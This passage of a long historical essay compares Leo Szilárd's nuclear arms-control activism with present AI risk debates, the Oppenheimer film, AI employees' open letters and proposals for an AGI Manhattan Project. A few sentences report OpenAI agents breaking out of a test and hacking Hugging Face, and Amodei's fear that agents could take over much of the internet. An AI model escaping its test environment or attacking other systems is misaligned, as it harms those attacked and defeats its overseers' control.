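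The Pugwash conferences did last. Szilárd took part in the first one in 1957, although he was not their main organiser. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and co-founder of the conferences, would have preferred a mass movement. Szilárd argued that scientists should meet privately, and *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* credits him with winning the argument. If so, he helped to keep open a channel that Soviet and American scientists used for decades. He still found the conferences too formal, and in 1962 he began what he called the "angels project", in which junior officials and advisers from both sides would talk informally in smaller meetings. The head of Kennedy's arms-control agency barred its staff from taking part, and the Soviets withdrew in August 1963.

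In October 1960, Szilárd left the hospital ward where he was a patient with bladder cancer to see Khrushchev. He brought him a razor and promised to send blades as long as there was no war. Khrushchev said that if war came, nobody would have time to shave. They discussed Berlin, regional police forces and a direct line between Moscow and Washington. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that Khrushchev agreed to the line, while Bernstein says only that they talked about it.

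The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hot line in 1963. Szilárd had proposed one three years earlier, but so had others, including the strategist Thomas Schelling. The Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a much more pressing reason, because their leaders had waited hours for each other's messages. Szilárd fled to Geneva in a panic and spent part of the crisis there. His proposal may have made the idea more familiar to Khrushchev, but it probably did not cause the agreement.

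His views also conflicted with the main arms-control success of the time, the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He had criticised the plans for enforcing a test ban, and he argued that some testing might help by producing mobile missiles that an enemy could not easily destroy. If both sides had such missiles, neither could strike first without being struck in return. Bernstein considers this an early version of mutual assured destruction and credits Szilárd with insight into why missile defences could speed up the arms race. Other strategists had more influence, and Bernstein concludes that Szilárd may have "contributed slightly" to easing the Cold War.

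### Stories and Senate campaigns

Szilárd put many of these ideas into *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). In the title story, an institute in Vienna claims that its dolphins have made scientific discoveries. It grows rich from a product that limits fertility, pays for political broadcasts and bribes politicians who obstruct peace. At the end the narrator admits that the scientists may have done everything themselves. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* credits the book with correctly predicting that the arms race would run down in the 1980s. Mian's figures show the world's stockpile peaking in 1986, which fits that date, but nothing suggests that the story helped to bring this about.

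Another of Szilárd's stories, "My Trial as a War Criminal", may have strengthened Sakharov's opposition to the arms race, but it did not start his protest. In the story, which Szilárd wrote in 1947, a court tries him for his part in the bomb. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that a Soviet weapons physicist read it after its republication in 1961 and translated it for Sakharov, who then began his campaign against the arms race. That order is wrong, because Sakharov had already warned about the health effects of nuclear tests in 1958.

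In 1961 Szilárd circulated another petition, criticising President Kennedy over the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Only about a sixth of National Academy of Sciences members signed it. Franck rebuked him and warned that scientists mistook their scientific reputations for proof of political judgement. Szilárd then gave up petitions as a way to influence decision-makers. People who hold up his 1945 petition as a model rarely mention this.

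In a speech he gave on eight campuses, beginning at Harvard in November 1961, Szilárd invited people to give 2 per cent of their income to candidates who supported arms control. He calculated that donations would go furthest in states with few people, since every state has two senators. The Council for a Livable World, which he founded in 1962, first backed George McGovern in South Dakota. McGovern won by 597 votes, so the Council's help could well have decided the race. The Council still raises money for candidates, so it is probably his most durable institution, though it is hard to tell how many Senate votes it has changed.

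### Who draws lessons from it now

Most AI risk writers stop before Szilárd's protest and arms-control work. None of MIRI's five published conclusions concerns anything he did after the letter to Roosevelt. AI Impacts also went no further, except to give the hot line a low rating. Russell, Yudkowsky, Soares and Aschenbrenner all take their scenes from 1933 to 1940. Belfield is an exception. He uses the July petition's warning about rival powers to suggest that dropping the bomb made the arms race worse, and he thinks the scientists gave up their power too easily in 1945.

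MIRI and AI Impacts were looking for people who acted before a danger existed, so it made sense to leave out Szilárd's protest and arms-control work, since the danger existed by 1945. But those were the years in which he learned by trial and error how a scientist can influence a government.

Physicists have paid more attention to those years. The American Physical Society gives an annual award in Szilárd's name, and Mian used his 2019 award lecture to draw four lessons about nuclear weapons. The first is that scientists should act together against injustice, as Szilárd proposed in the early 1930s with a scientific boycott of Japan over its attacks on China. The others are that they should take responsibility for their own work, press decision-makers and educate the public. Mian illustrates the second lesson with Szilárd's secrecy campaign and links it to later scientists who refused to work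 on weapons. The campaign is an awkward precedent for refusal, because Szilárd went on to work on the bomb for years, and Rotblat's resignation would fit better. A stronger example from Szilárd's life comes from Lindemann, who recalled in his reply to Groves that before the war Szilárd had wanted scientists to agree not to help anyone use chain reactions to kill.

Pugwash is an obvious precedent for talks about AI between scientists in rival countries. The closest equivalent so far is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. In a statement from their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War. Anyone who proposes a Pugwash for AI can use Szilárd's argument for privacy, but Rotblat and Russell are better models for building the organisation.

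Alex Glaser, also of Princeton, addresses AI directly in his award lecture, *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025). He takes nuclear fusion and then AI and robotics as examples of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and asks, "What would Szilard do?" He suggests that scientists build a community, design technologies that are hard to turn to military use and help inform policy. He also says public pressure played a major part in reducing the nuclear threat in the past, and quotes Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists* (1962): "What concerns everyone can only be resolved by everyone." Szilárd might not have given that answer. He tried to educate the public, but he distrusted mass movements and thought scientists understood most problems better than voters or politicians did.

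## How the Oppenheimer film and AI workers' letters used the comparison

Glaser asked what Szilárd would do, but most people who have publicly compared AI with the bomb since 2023 have talked about Oppenheimer. The main reason is Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, which opened in the United States and Britain on 21 July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It grossed more than $976 million worldwide and won seven Academy Awards, including best picture. Szilárd appears in it, but the film dramatises only one of the episodes that AI risk writers cite, his petition.

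### Szilárd in the film

Szilárd, played by the Hungarian actor Máté Haumann, appears in the film mainly among the Chicago scientists, with Fermi and a younger physicist, David Hill. He and Hill ask Oppenheimer to sign the petition on the use of the bomb against Japan, and Oppenheimer refuses. Nolan compressed events, since Szilárd had left it to Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. The scene is still fair to both men, because Oppenheimer did oppose the petition.

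Hill, who signed the real petition, returns late in the film to testify against Lewis Strauss. Strauss had worked to remove Oppenheimer's security clearance and now seeks Senate confirmation to a cabinet post. Dannen (2023), who has researched Szilárd's life for many years, objected in *Oppenheimer Hero* that Strauss lost the confirmation for reasons other than his treatment of Oppenheimer. In the film, Hill's protest on Oppenheimer's behalf succeeds, while Szilárd's is refused.

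Aaronson, in *Long-awaited Shtetl-Optimized Barbenheimer post!*, listed Szilárd among the significant characters but complained that Nolan's three-hour film had no time for the scientific turning points, starting with Szilárd's idea for a chain reaction. A Physics World writer's only quibble was that Nolan had played Szilárd down. The film also leaves out Szilárd's secrecy campaign. *'Oppenheimer': 5 facts for history teachers and students to know* (2024) points out that the characters mention the 1939 letter only in passing and call it "Einstein's letter", although Szilárd wrote it.

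Nolan said in Michigan Public's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world* (2023) that he wrote the script in the first person, to put the audience inside Oppenheimer's head. That explains these gaps, because the London kerb, the patent and the letters to journal editors were not part of Oppenheimer's life. But it also means that viewers meet Szilárd as a man who objects near the end, and do not learn that he had feared this weapon for a decade and helped bring it to the government's attention.

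### What Nolan said about AI

The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" reached the public largely through Nolan's interviews. Shortly before the film opened, he spoke on a panel in New York with the journalist Chuck Todd. According to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*, he said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment" and were looking to history for guidance on scientists' responsibility for technologies with unintended consequences. Quartz reports that he called it "terrifying" that technology companies might refuse responsibility for what their AI did, especially since he expected armed forces to put such systems in charge of nuclear weapons one day. He repeated the remark about researchers to Michigan Public in August.

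Nolan named none of these researchers and had a film to promote, so his remark is second-hand evidence of how they talk. It is still believable, because Maria Streshinsky, who interviewed him for the July/August 2023 issue of WIRED, had repeatedly heard the comparison in her office and in meetings. Many of the speakers on generative AI at the TED conference in Vancouver had also brought up the bomb. The comparison evidently did not commit them to caution, since one speaker, who had grown up in Los Alamos, concluded that the only way to keep world order was to have better AI weapons as a deterrent.

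In WIRED, Nolan called the bomb the "best analogy" for releasing a new technology without thinking, but he put nuclear weapons in a class of their own. He also thought AI's inventors would find it harder to excuse themselves. The atomic scientists, he said, kept telling the government that fission was a fact of nature and that there was "no hiding it", which he thought would be very hard to say about AI. His description fits some of the scientists well, but not Szilárd, who spent much of 1939 and 1940 trying to keep fission findings secret and sometimes succeeded.

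His sharpest remarks were about inventors who ask for regulation. He called such requests "very disingenuous" and "the oldest political trick" of technology companies, saying the companies know that elected officials cannot understand the subject. He contrasted these inventors with Oppenheimer, who tried to work from within the government after the war but "still got crushed". The first complaint is about sincerity, while the second is about power and would apply to a sincere scientist as well.

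Nolan did not always bring up AI when he discussed the film. In a long interview with Mecklin (2023) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, neither he nor Mecklin mentioned AI or Szilárd. They talked about the bomb, and Nolan said his greatest fear was that people would come to treat small nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. One reader complained that both the article and the film left out the British work on the bomb. Leaving out that work is more serious than leaving out the letter of 1939, if the British report did more than the letter to start the American programme.

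### Oppenheimer or Szilárd

In 2023, most commentators used "Oppenheimer moment" to describe a builder's regret. Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* applied the phrase to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had wondered aloud whether he had done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT. It also applied it to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such systems, who left Google that May and said that part of him regretted his life's work. Altman had hoped the film *Oppenheimer* would inspire children to become physicists, but thought it had failed to. Vice cited his reaction as evidence that the people building AI had missed the point.

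Regret is an odd guide because it comes after the decision. Oppenheimer supported the use of the first bombs, and he campaigned for international control and opposed the hydrogen bomb only after they had been dropped. Even his regret is hard to make out. Aaronson says that people in the film press Oppenheimer for three hours on what he believes, and that every answer seems "painfully wrung from him". An AI researcher who took him as a model could keep building and expect to feel troubled later.

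Szilárd's case is different because he warned before there was anything to regret and protested while the government could still change its mind. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, asks in *AI’s Oppenheimer moment?* whether the engineers and scientists who worked on atomic energy in the Second World War could have seen where it was going and "done something to control or limit it". Szilárd did see it, and he tried secrecy, a memorandum, a committee and a petition.

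Szilárd and Oppenheimer differed less than this contrast suggests, however. Szilárd also helped build the bomb, and he stayed on the project until the end of the war. He differed from Oppenheimer mostly in when he acted on his doubts and how hard he tried to recruit others. The researchers Nolan described are asking about their responsibilities before the harm has happened, so they are closer to Szilárd in the spring of 1945 than to Oppenheimer, even though they call this their "Oppenheimer moment."

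Oppenheimer also tends to get credit for what other people did. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Oppenheimer’ Moment and governing advances in science* (2024), a commentary from the Bulletin, describes the magazine's founders as "J. Robert Oppenheimer, Albert Einstein and other scientists" who developed the first atomic weapons. Einstein did not work on the bomb. Mecklin's introduction to his interview more carefully credits the founding to a group of Manhattan Project scientists and engineers, and identifies Oppenheimer as the first chairman of the magazine's board of sponsors. The group came from Szilárd's laboratory in Chicago.

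Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, avoided choosing between the two men. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has worked on AI, was speaking before a private screening to an audience that included many AI workers. He described a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent, and who kept working there because "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". He then described five bomb scientists, not including Szilárd, for his listeners to compare themselves with. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed secrets to the Soviet Union, which Nielsen attributed to real moral concern and terrible judgement. Robert Wilson joined because of the Nazis, half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, and later regretted staying. The other two were Oppenheimer and Rotblat.

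Nielsen admired Rotblat most. He conceded that Rotblat had not expected his resignation to affect the bomb, but argued that it started the thinking that led Rotblat to found the Pugwash conferences. On this view, a choice with no immediate effect can still shape what the person does next. That is a good reply to anyone who stays in a job because they think leaving would make no difference, though Rotblat's decision to campaign seems to have come as much from Hiroshima as from his resignation. Nielsen was uneasy about the exercise and told his audience that he was not yet confident which choices to recommend.

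### The few who named Szilárd

Very few commentators connected Szilárd himself with AI. Three who did were a political scientist, a historian and a professor of ethics, all writing for general readers.

The fullest case is in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an Atlantic article by John Mark Hansen of the University of Chicago. He thinks that Oppenheimer ended as a martyr and that AI developers should look to the Chicago scientists instead. He draws three lessons from them: knowledge cannot be taken back, so scientists must tell their leaders what it makes possible, as Szilárd did in 1939; its effects can still be regulated; and civilians should make the major decisions openly, through democratic institutions. Hansen compares the Army's secrecy with the private ownership of AI research because both exclude the public from decisions that concern it.

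The comparison between Army secrecy and corporate secrecy is the best part of the essay, because corporate secrecy is something AI employees could work to change. The history is weaker. Hansen writes that the 1939 letter launched the Manhattan Project, which overstates its role, and he praises the Chicago scientists for fighting secrecy without mentioning that Szilárd had organised it first. His first lesson is also hard to reconcile with Szilárd's secrecy campaign, which was meant to keep knowledge from spreading. He credits the scientists with helping to make 1945 the only time anyone has used nuclear weapons in war, and they may have helped, but the fear of retaliation did too.

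Jennet Conant, a historian of the Manhattan Project and a granddaughter of James Conant, wrote in the Californian magazine Alta that Szilárd, Bohr and Franck were the most outspoken of the scientists who worried about the bomb in the spring of 1945. She compared the Franck Report to the open letter of spring 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signers of both worried about what would follow the arrival of a new technology, but the Franck Report was a secret document by people inside the project, whereas most of the best-known signers of the 2023 letter worked outside the leading AI companies.

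The third writer, Michael Posner, who teaches at New York University, opens *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* with the letter to Roosevelt. He then describes the alarm that spread among the scientists, who he says saw science moving faster than society's ability to set limits and felt impotent. He sees AI engineers in the same position. He describes the letter as a call for a nuclear weapons programme, which is more than Einstein asked for. The scientists were also not always impotent, as the defeat of the May–Johnson bill showed.

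None of the three draws on 1933 or Szilárd's attempts to stop publication, the episodes that AI risk writers discuss most. MIRI wanted to know whether early preparation works, while Hansen, Conant and Posner wanted to know what people who are already building something owe to everyone else. They therefore began at the point in Szilárd's story where forum discussions usually end.

Dario Amodei, who works in AI at Anthropic, is the most prominent person to choose Szilárd over Oppenheimer. He stated this choice in June 2026 and signed an open letter the next month.

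### A Right to Warn

AI company staff published an earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The letter does not mention Szilárd.

The signers asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They should let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They should support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets, and they should not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

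The letter was about permission to speak, not about any decision on AI. Szilárd lacked that permission in August 1945, when Groves had the petition made secret again after the bombing. But a physicist who talked could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, while the AI employees mostly risked losing their jobs and, at OpenAI, shares they had already earned. Only the month before the letter, OpenAI had said it would stop using departing employees' shares to keep them quiet.

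### Pacing the Frontier

The letter Amodei signed was *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, and there were 1,224 by the next day. They came from nearly a dozen companies. In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Metz and Ghaffary also name Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, as signatories.

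The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to using AI to automate AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare a way of slowing AI and took no position on whether to use it yet. Some headlines overstated this as a demand to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Mowshowitz also admired the drafting. The text does not spell out the worst outcomes, so people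 could sign without accepting any particular account of the danger.

He also took the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified" of what may happen next, but the signatures cannot show that. If the wording lets people sign despite doubts about the stronger claims, some signers probably have such doubts. The letter does show that more than a thousand people with inside knowledge thought the risk real enough to prepare for.

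Neither Gold nor Metz and Ghaffary mention Szilárd, and nor does the letter. One signer, Laura Weidinger, reached for electricity as her comparison. Anyone who does think of the petition of July 1945 should notice how differently the two began:

| | Szilárd petition | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 70 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Publicity | Secret for at least a decade | On a public website at once |
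| Timing | The day after the first test, three weeks before Hiroshima | Before the automation of AI research that the signers feared |
| Request | Conditions on one government's use of a weapon | Government help in building tools to pace private companies |
| Employer | Groves held it back and sought evidence against Szilárd | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |

Truman probably never saw Szilárd's petition, but publicity got the 2026 signers an audience with less effort. Donald Trump was answering reporters' questions about AI regulation that same week, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Trump did not agree with the signers, however. According to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said the government was looking at controls but he did not want to restrict the companies and let China get ahead.

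The employers' support meant that signing carried little risk at OpenAI or Anthropic, so a signature there is weaker evidence of conviction than one in Chicago in 1945, where some signers may have lost their careers. But it also made the request more practical, because companies that want a way to slow down together are more likely to accept one. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment to CNN.

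Nolan's earlier complaint about inventors who ask to be regulated applies here with some force, since executives who can slow their own work were asking the government to arrange it. The signers answered that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, partly accepted the complaint in a comment beside his signature, saying he wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

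Szilárd had tried a voluntary approach in his 1939 secrecy campaign. It failed partly for the reason the signers gave, since Joliot-Curie's team feared a rival would publish first.

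## Does Szilárd's case carry over to AI?

People who study AI keep returning to the making of the atomic bomb partly because historians have documented it unusually well. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives another reason, which is that all five major powers in the Second World War attempted a bomb, so readers can compare what helped each programme and what stopped it. He expected AI to differ in some ways, since the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies might do much of the work that national programmes had done. He hoped these differences would prevent another arms race.

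Ord published the report in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was right about the companies, but they have since raced each other quite hard.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons accepts that nuclear weapons and AI both let one person make enormous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people use to do harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer mainly to investors.

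She also compares how people guard the two technologies. The US Defense Department uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies make money by spreading their product quickly and widely, so the same standard would conflict with their business model.

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls the bomb "purely a device of death". That description doesn't fit AI. Dario Amodei, for example, believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Slowing AI may therefore delay things that a country's citizens want, whereas giving up bombs takes away nothing they use.

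These are good objections to treating a finished AI system like a finished bomb, and they matter for anyone who wants to copy nuclear treaties. They have less force against comparisons with Szilárd in 1939, when there was no bomb to guard and fission also promised peaceful uses. Szilárd had expected nuclear energy to bring an industrial revolution, and Joliot-Curie's team was filing patents for a reactor. AI today probably has more in common with fission in 1939 than with the bomb in 1945.

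### The proposals for a government project

The proposal for a new Manhattan Project is the most direct attempt to apply the history to AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028, because he thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to a start-up. Five months later, in November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to Foreign Policy, Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin has called for a similar effort, so the idea has support in both parties.

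The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to the commission on the day its report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommended a race. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, called for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were for an industry worth a trillion yuan, which suggested ordinary economic ambition. Lovely did not rule out that China was racing, but he asked why the commission, if it had evidence, had left it out.

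Lovely reprinted a comment by the essayist Gwern that drew on the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had recently talked to investors, officials and researchers in China. By Gwern's account, Hsu found that China could do excellent work once the government set a clear target, but that nobody had made AGI a target; the Chinese expected to let the Americans go first and catch up cheaply. Gwern asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or so, since its success would give every other country a reason to start.

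Neither side says much about 1939. The commission borrowed the Manhattan Project's name but left out how the project began. Aschenbrenner cites Szilárd on secrecy. Lovely uses the missile gap as his precedent, although his article links to Belfield's essay, which covers both cases. Gwern refers to the end of the war, when the project's leaders knew that Germany and Japan had no rival programme. He thinks they should have asked what they would do after winning.

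The commission's request is closer to Bush's approach to Roosevelt in 1941 than to Einstein's letter of 1939, which asked for very little. Bush brought the MAUD report's detailed case for a bomb, and even so, the plant for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times the British estimate, by Ord's reckoning. The commission asked for an effort on the scale of 1942 without a technical case like Bush's. It did not offer any specific investment strategy, according to a news summary in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

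Some hawks draw a different lesson. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the Manhattan Project's success to talent and steady research funding, and credits China with applying both. The point about talent has good support. Ord thinks Germany's main handicap was a lack of exceptional scientists, many of whom Hitler had driven out. Half the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 emigrated. This supports welcoming foreign researchers, as the United States welcomed Szilárd, whether or not there is an AI race.

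### Seeing what a rival is doing

Belfield's warning about a race against no one applies to AI only if the rival is imaginary. The American companies plainly have real rivals, because they sell competing products and publish their test scores. China is the doubtful case, and people arguing about it often confuse what a country can do with what it has decided to do. Germany had the means to attempt a bomb; Ord points out that it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it never decided to spend that much on uranium, and outsiders could not easily see that. Hsu describes China in 2024 as similarly able but indifferent, though the account relies on one traveller's conversations and is now two years old.

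Ord gives an example of scientists starting work on a weapon because they didn't know what a rival was doing. After the Chicago reactor worked in December 1942, American scientists realised that a reactor's radioactive waste could poison an enemy's food. They feared that Germany had built a reactor years earlier and might use its waste this way. By the middle of 1943, some of the leading scientists were working out which radioactive substances would be easiest to make and would do the most harm inside the body. Germany had no such weapon, and the Americans dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

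But better information about a rival slows a race only if the rival turns out to be behind or uninterested. Ord thinks accurate news about Germany before 1942 would probably have sped up the American work. And if the Germans had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their own programme.

Belfield's view that Szilárd's alarm backfired is a useful caution about claims of a Chinese crash programme, but it does not describe the race between American companies. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying what each side is doing, whereas nobody offered Szilárd anything similar in 1939.

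### Keeping results secret

Szilárd had to persuade independent physicists in several countries not to publish, and his effort failed because of one refusal in Paris. An AI company can tell its staff not to publish. Since only a few companies lead the field, withholding a result is easier now than it was in 1939.

A determined thief may still get the result. Ord guesses that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas in AI would leak within roughly two months to two years, as key ideas did from the American and British bomb programmes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a capable state without government help.

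Ord concludes from the leaks that if rivals are only months behind, the leading team has to do its safety work as it goes along. It won't have time to build powerful AI first and work on safety just before the AI becomes dangerous, as some people have proposed. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of one or two years to spend on safety, but a lead that long is at the lucky end of the range Ord estimates for a country.

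Ord also has evidence that publication does less harm than Szilárd feared. In 1940 Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review*. The Germans do not appear to have noticed it, and a rival can't use a paper without knowing that it matters. This episode further weakens the story that withholding Fermi's figure kept Germany from building the bomb, although Ord thinks the missing figure probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water.

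Ord thinks the most valuable secret was that a bomb was possible at all. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work, and the Soviet programme expanded at once after Hiroshima showed that it did. AI companies cannot keep the equivalent secret, because each release shows the public what their systems can do, but they can hide how they built them, at least for a while.

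Withholding results works best when the people involved decide together. If several laboratories each judge for themselves whether a result is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, even if the others are right to worry. Ord praises the March 1939 meeting at which Fermi agreed to go by the majority, because it avoided this problem. Szilárd's campaign is therefore a fair model for delaying a particular technique, provided the leading companies agree to the delay, but a much weaker one for keeping powerful AI itself from spreading.

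### Money from companies instead of governments

In the 1940s only a government could pay for a bomb. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, after the government had committed to it. All scientific research took only about 8 per cent of the total. Most of the money went on enormous plants that no private investor would have built, so convincing the president mattered a great deal.

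AI has developed without that step. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* distinguishes the AI race from nuclear arms races on the ground that most advances in AI come from industry. A letter to the White House cannot start a programme that companies have already started, though it could enlarge one or put it under military control. The fear that another Einstein–Szilárd letter will set off the race is therefore out of date. A warning can still attract investors, who can act without waiting for a committee to report.

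The source of the money also changes what protest can do. Szilárd had no influence over the Manhattan Project's budget, and the Army could keep his petition from the president. AI employees can take their skills to a competitor, and companies compete hard for the best of them. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that the project's lesson for AI is that scientists have considerable influence, and so a heavy responsibility. That is truer of AI researchers in 2026 than it was of Szilárd in 1945. But a researcher who leaves one company for a rival has not slowed AI development. Protest needs either many people acting at once or a law that binds every company. The defeat of the May–Johnson bill is a better precedent for that than Szilárd's petition.

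### Did the warnings help to build the companies?

Some people think that AI warnings have already had the effect that critics attribute to Szilárd's letter. The best evidence comes from the founders of AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public when Musk sued OpenAI, which the two men had launched with others in December 2015. Altman's reasoning resembles that of 1939 more closely than anything the commission wrote, because he began from fear of the technology and then proposed building it before a rival did.

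In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is among Altman's fiercest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI. Anthropic has a similar origin. Its founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed by how fast the company was moving, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

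After the commission called for a Manhattan Project, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they had spent the day crying. "And we contributed to this," the commenter added, because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essays. Another reader, replying to Belfield, wrote that Japan "supposedly" began its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing about the dangers of such weapons and calling for a ban, which led the Japanese to assume that the West already had them. The reader gave no source. If the story is true, it fits the charge against AI writers better than Szilárd's letter does, because Szilárd wanted the American government to support uranium research, whereas Yudkowsky wanted people to be careful and some of them founded AI companies.

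One reply to the charge is that the technology would have come anyway. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, neural networks were already beating older methods at recognising images, and chips were getting cheaper. This is a reasonable argument, and Wellerstein makes the same kind of argument about the letter.

Amodei gives a different defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He says Anthropic set out to show that a company could be careful and still succeed, so that others would have to compete on safety. On this view, founding another company was a way of acting on the warning.

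A reader of Belfield's essay thought that AI companies should stop excusing their work by assuming that somebody else is ahead. Suppose that three companies each reason that the other two would carry on without them. Each may be right that its withdrawal would change little. But if all three act on this reasoning, the race consists entirely of companies that believe they make no difference. Belfield makes the same kind of argument about the bomb, blaming the scientists as a group even if no single one of them was decisive.

 

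The evidence against the AI writers is stronger in one respect than the evidence against Szilárd. Founders of AI companies have said that warnings motivated them, whereas the officials who sped up the bomb in 1941 were responding to newer British and American findings. The AI warnings probably hastened the founding of particular companies, but it is much harder to tell whether they hastened the technology.

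In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), a reading of Rhodes's book, Roberto Tallarita finds the bomb scientists' reasons for carrying on "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will almost certainly build it. Barak says much the same about weapons after reading about the hydrogen bomb. The wartime record supports this less than they suggest, because five powers looked into the bomb and only one made an all-out effort to build it.

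### Evidence before disaster

Ord recalls that at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers and safety experts both claimed to be making "conservative" assumptions. The researchers meant that progress would be no faster than expected, and the safety experts meant that it might be faster. Fermi and Szilárd had disagreed in the same way about the chain reaction. They could settle their disagreement by counting neutrons, but nobody in Puerto Rico had a comparable test.

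There is more to observe now. Amodei thinks slowing AI down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide rich evidence of what goes wrong. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

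This fits the more hopeful of AI Impacts' two interpretations, that people preparing for a danger usually get some feedback. It also strengthens the case for treating Szilárd as a model of foresight, because people who warn about AI can now point to incidents, as he could point to neutrons after March 1939. The incidents are weaker evidence than the neutrons, because they show that AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not intend, but not how much worse this will get as the systems improve.

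Ord's history also shows that a calculation can be wrong even when people depend on it. In 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and concluded that this could not happen. They were right, but because the work was secret, no outsider checked it. In 1954 the scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons for a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as they predicted. Ord doubts that scientists who could make such a mistake had enough reason to be confident in 1942. He suggests that a second team should have worked through the problem separately, and a third should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

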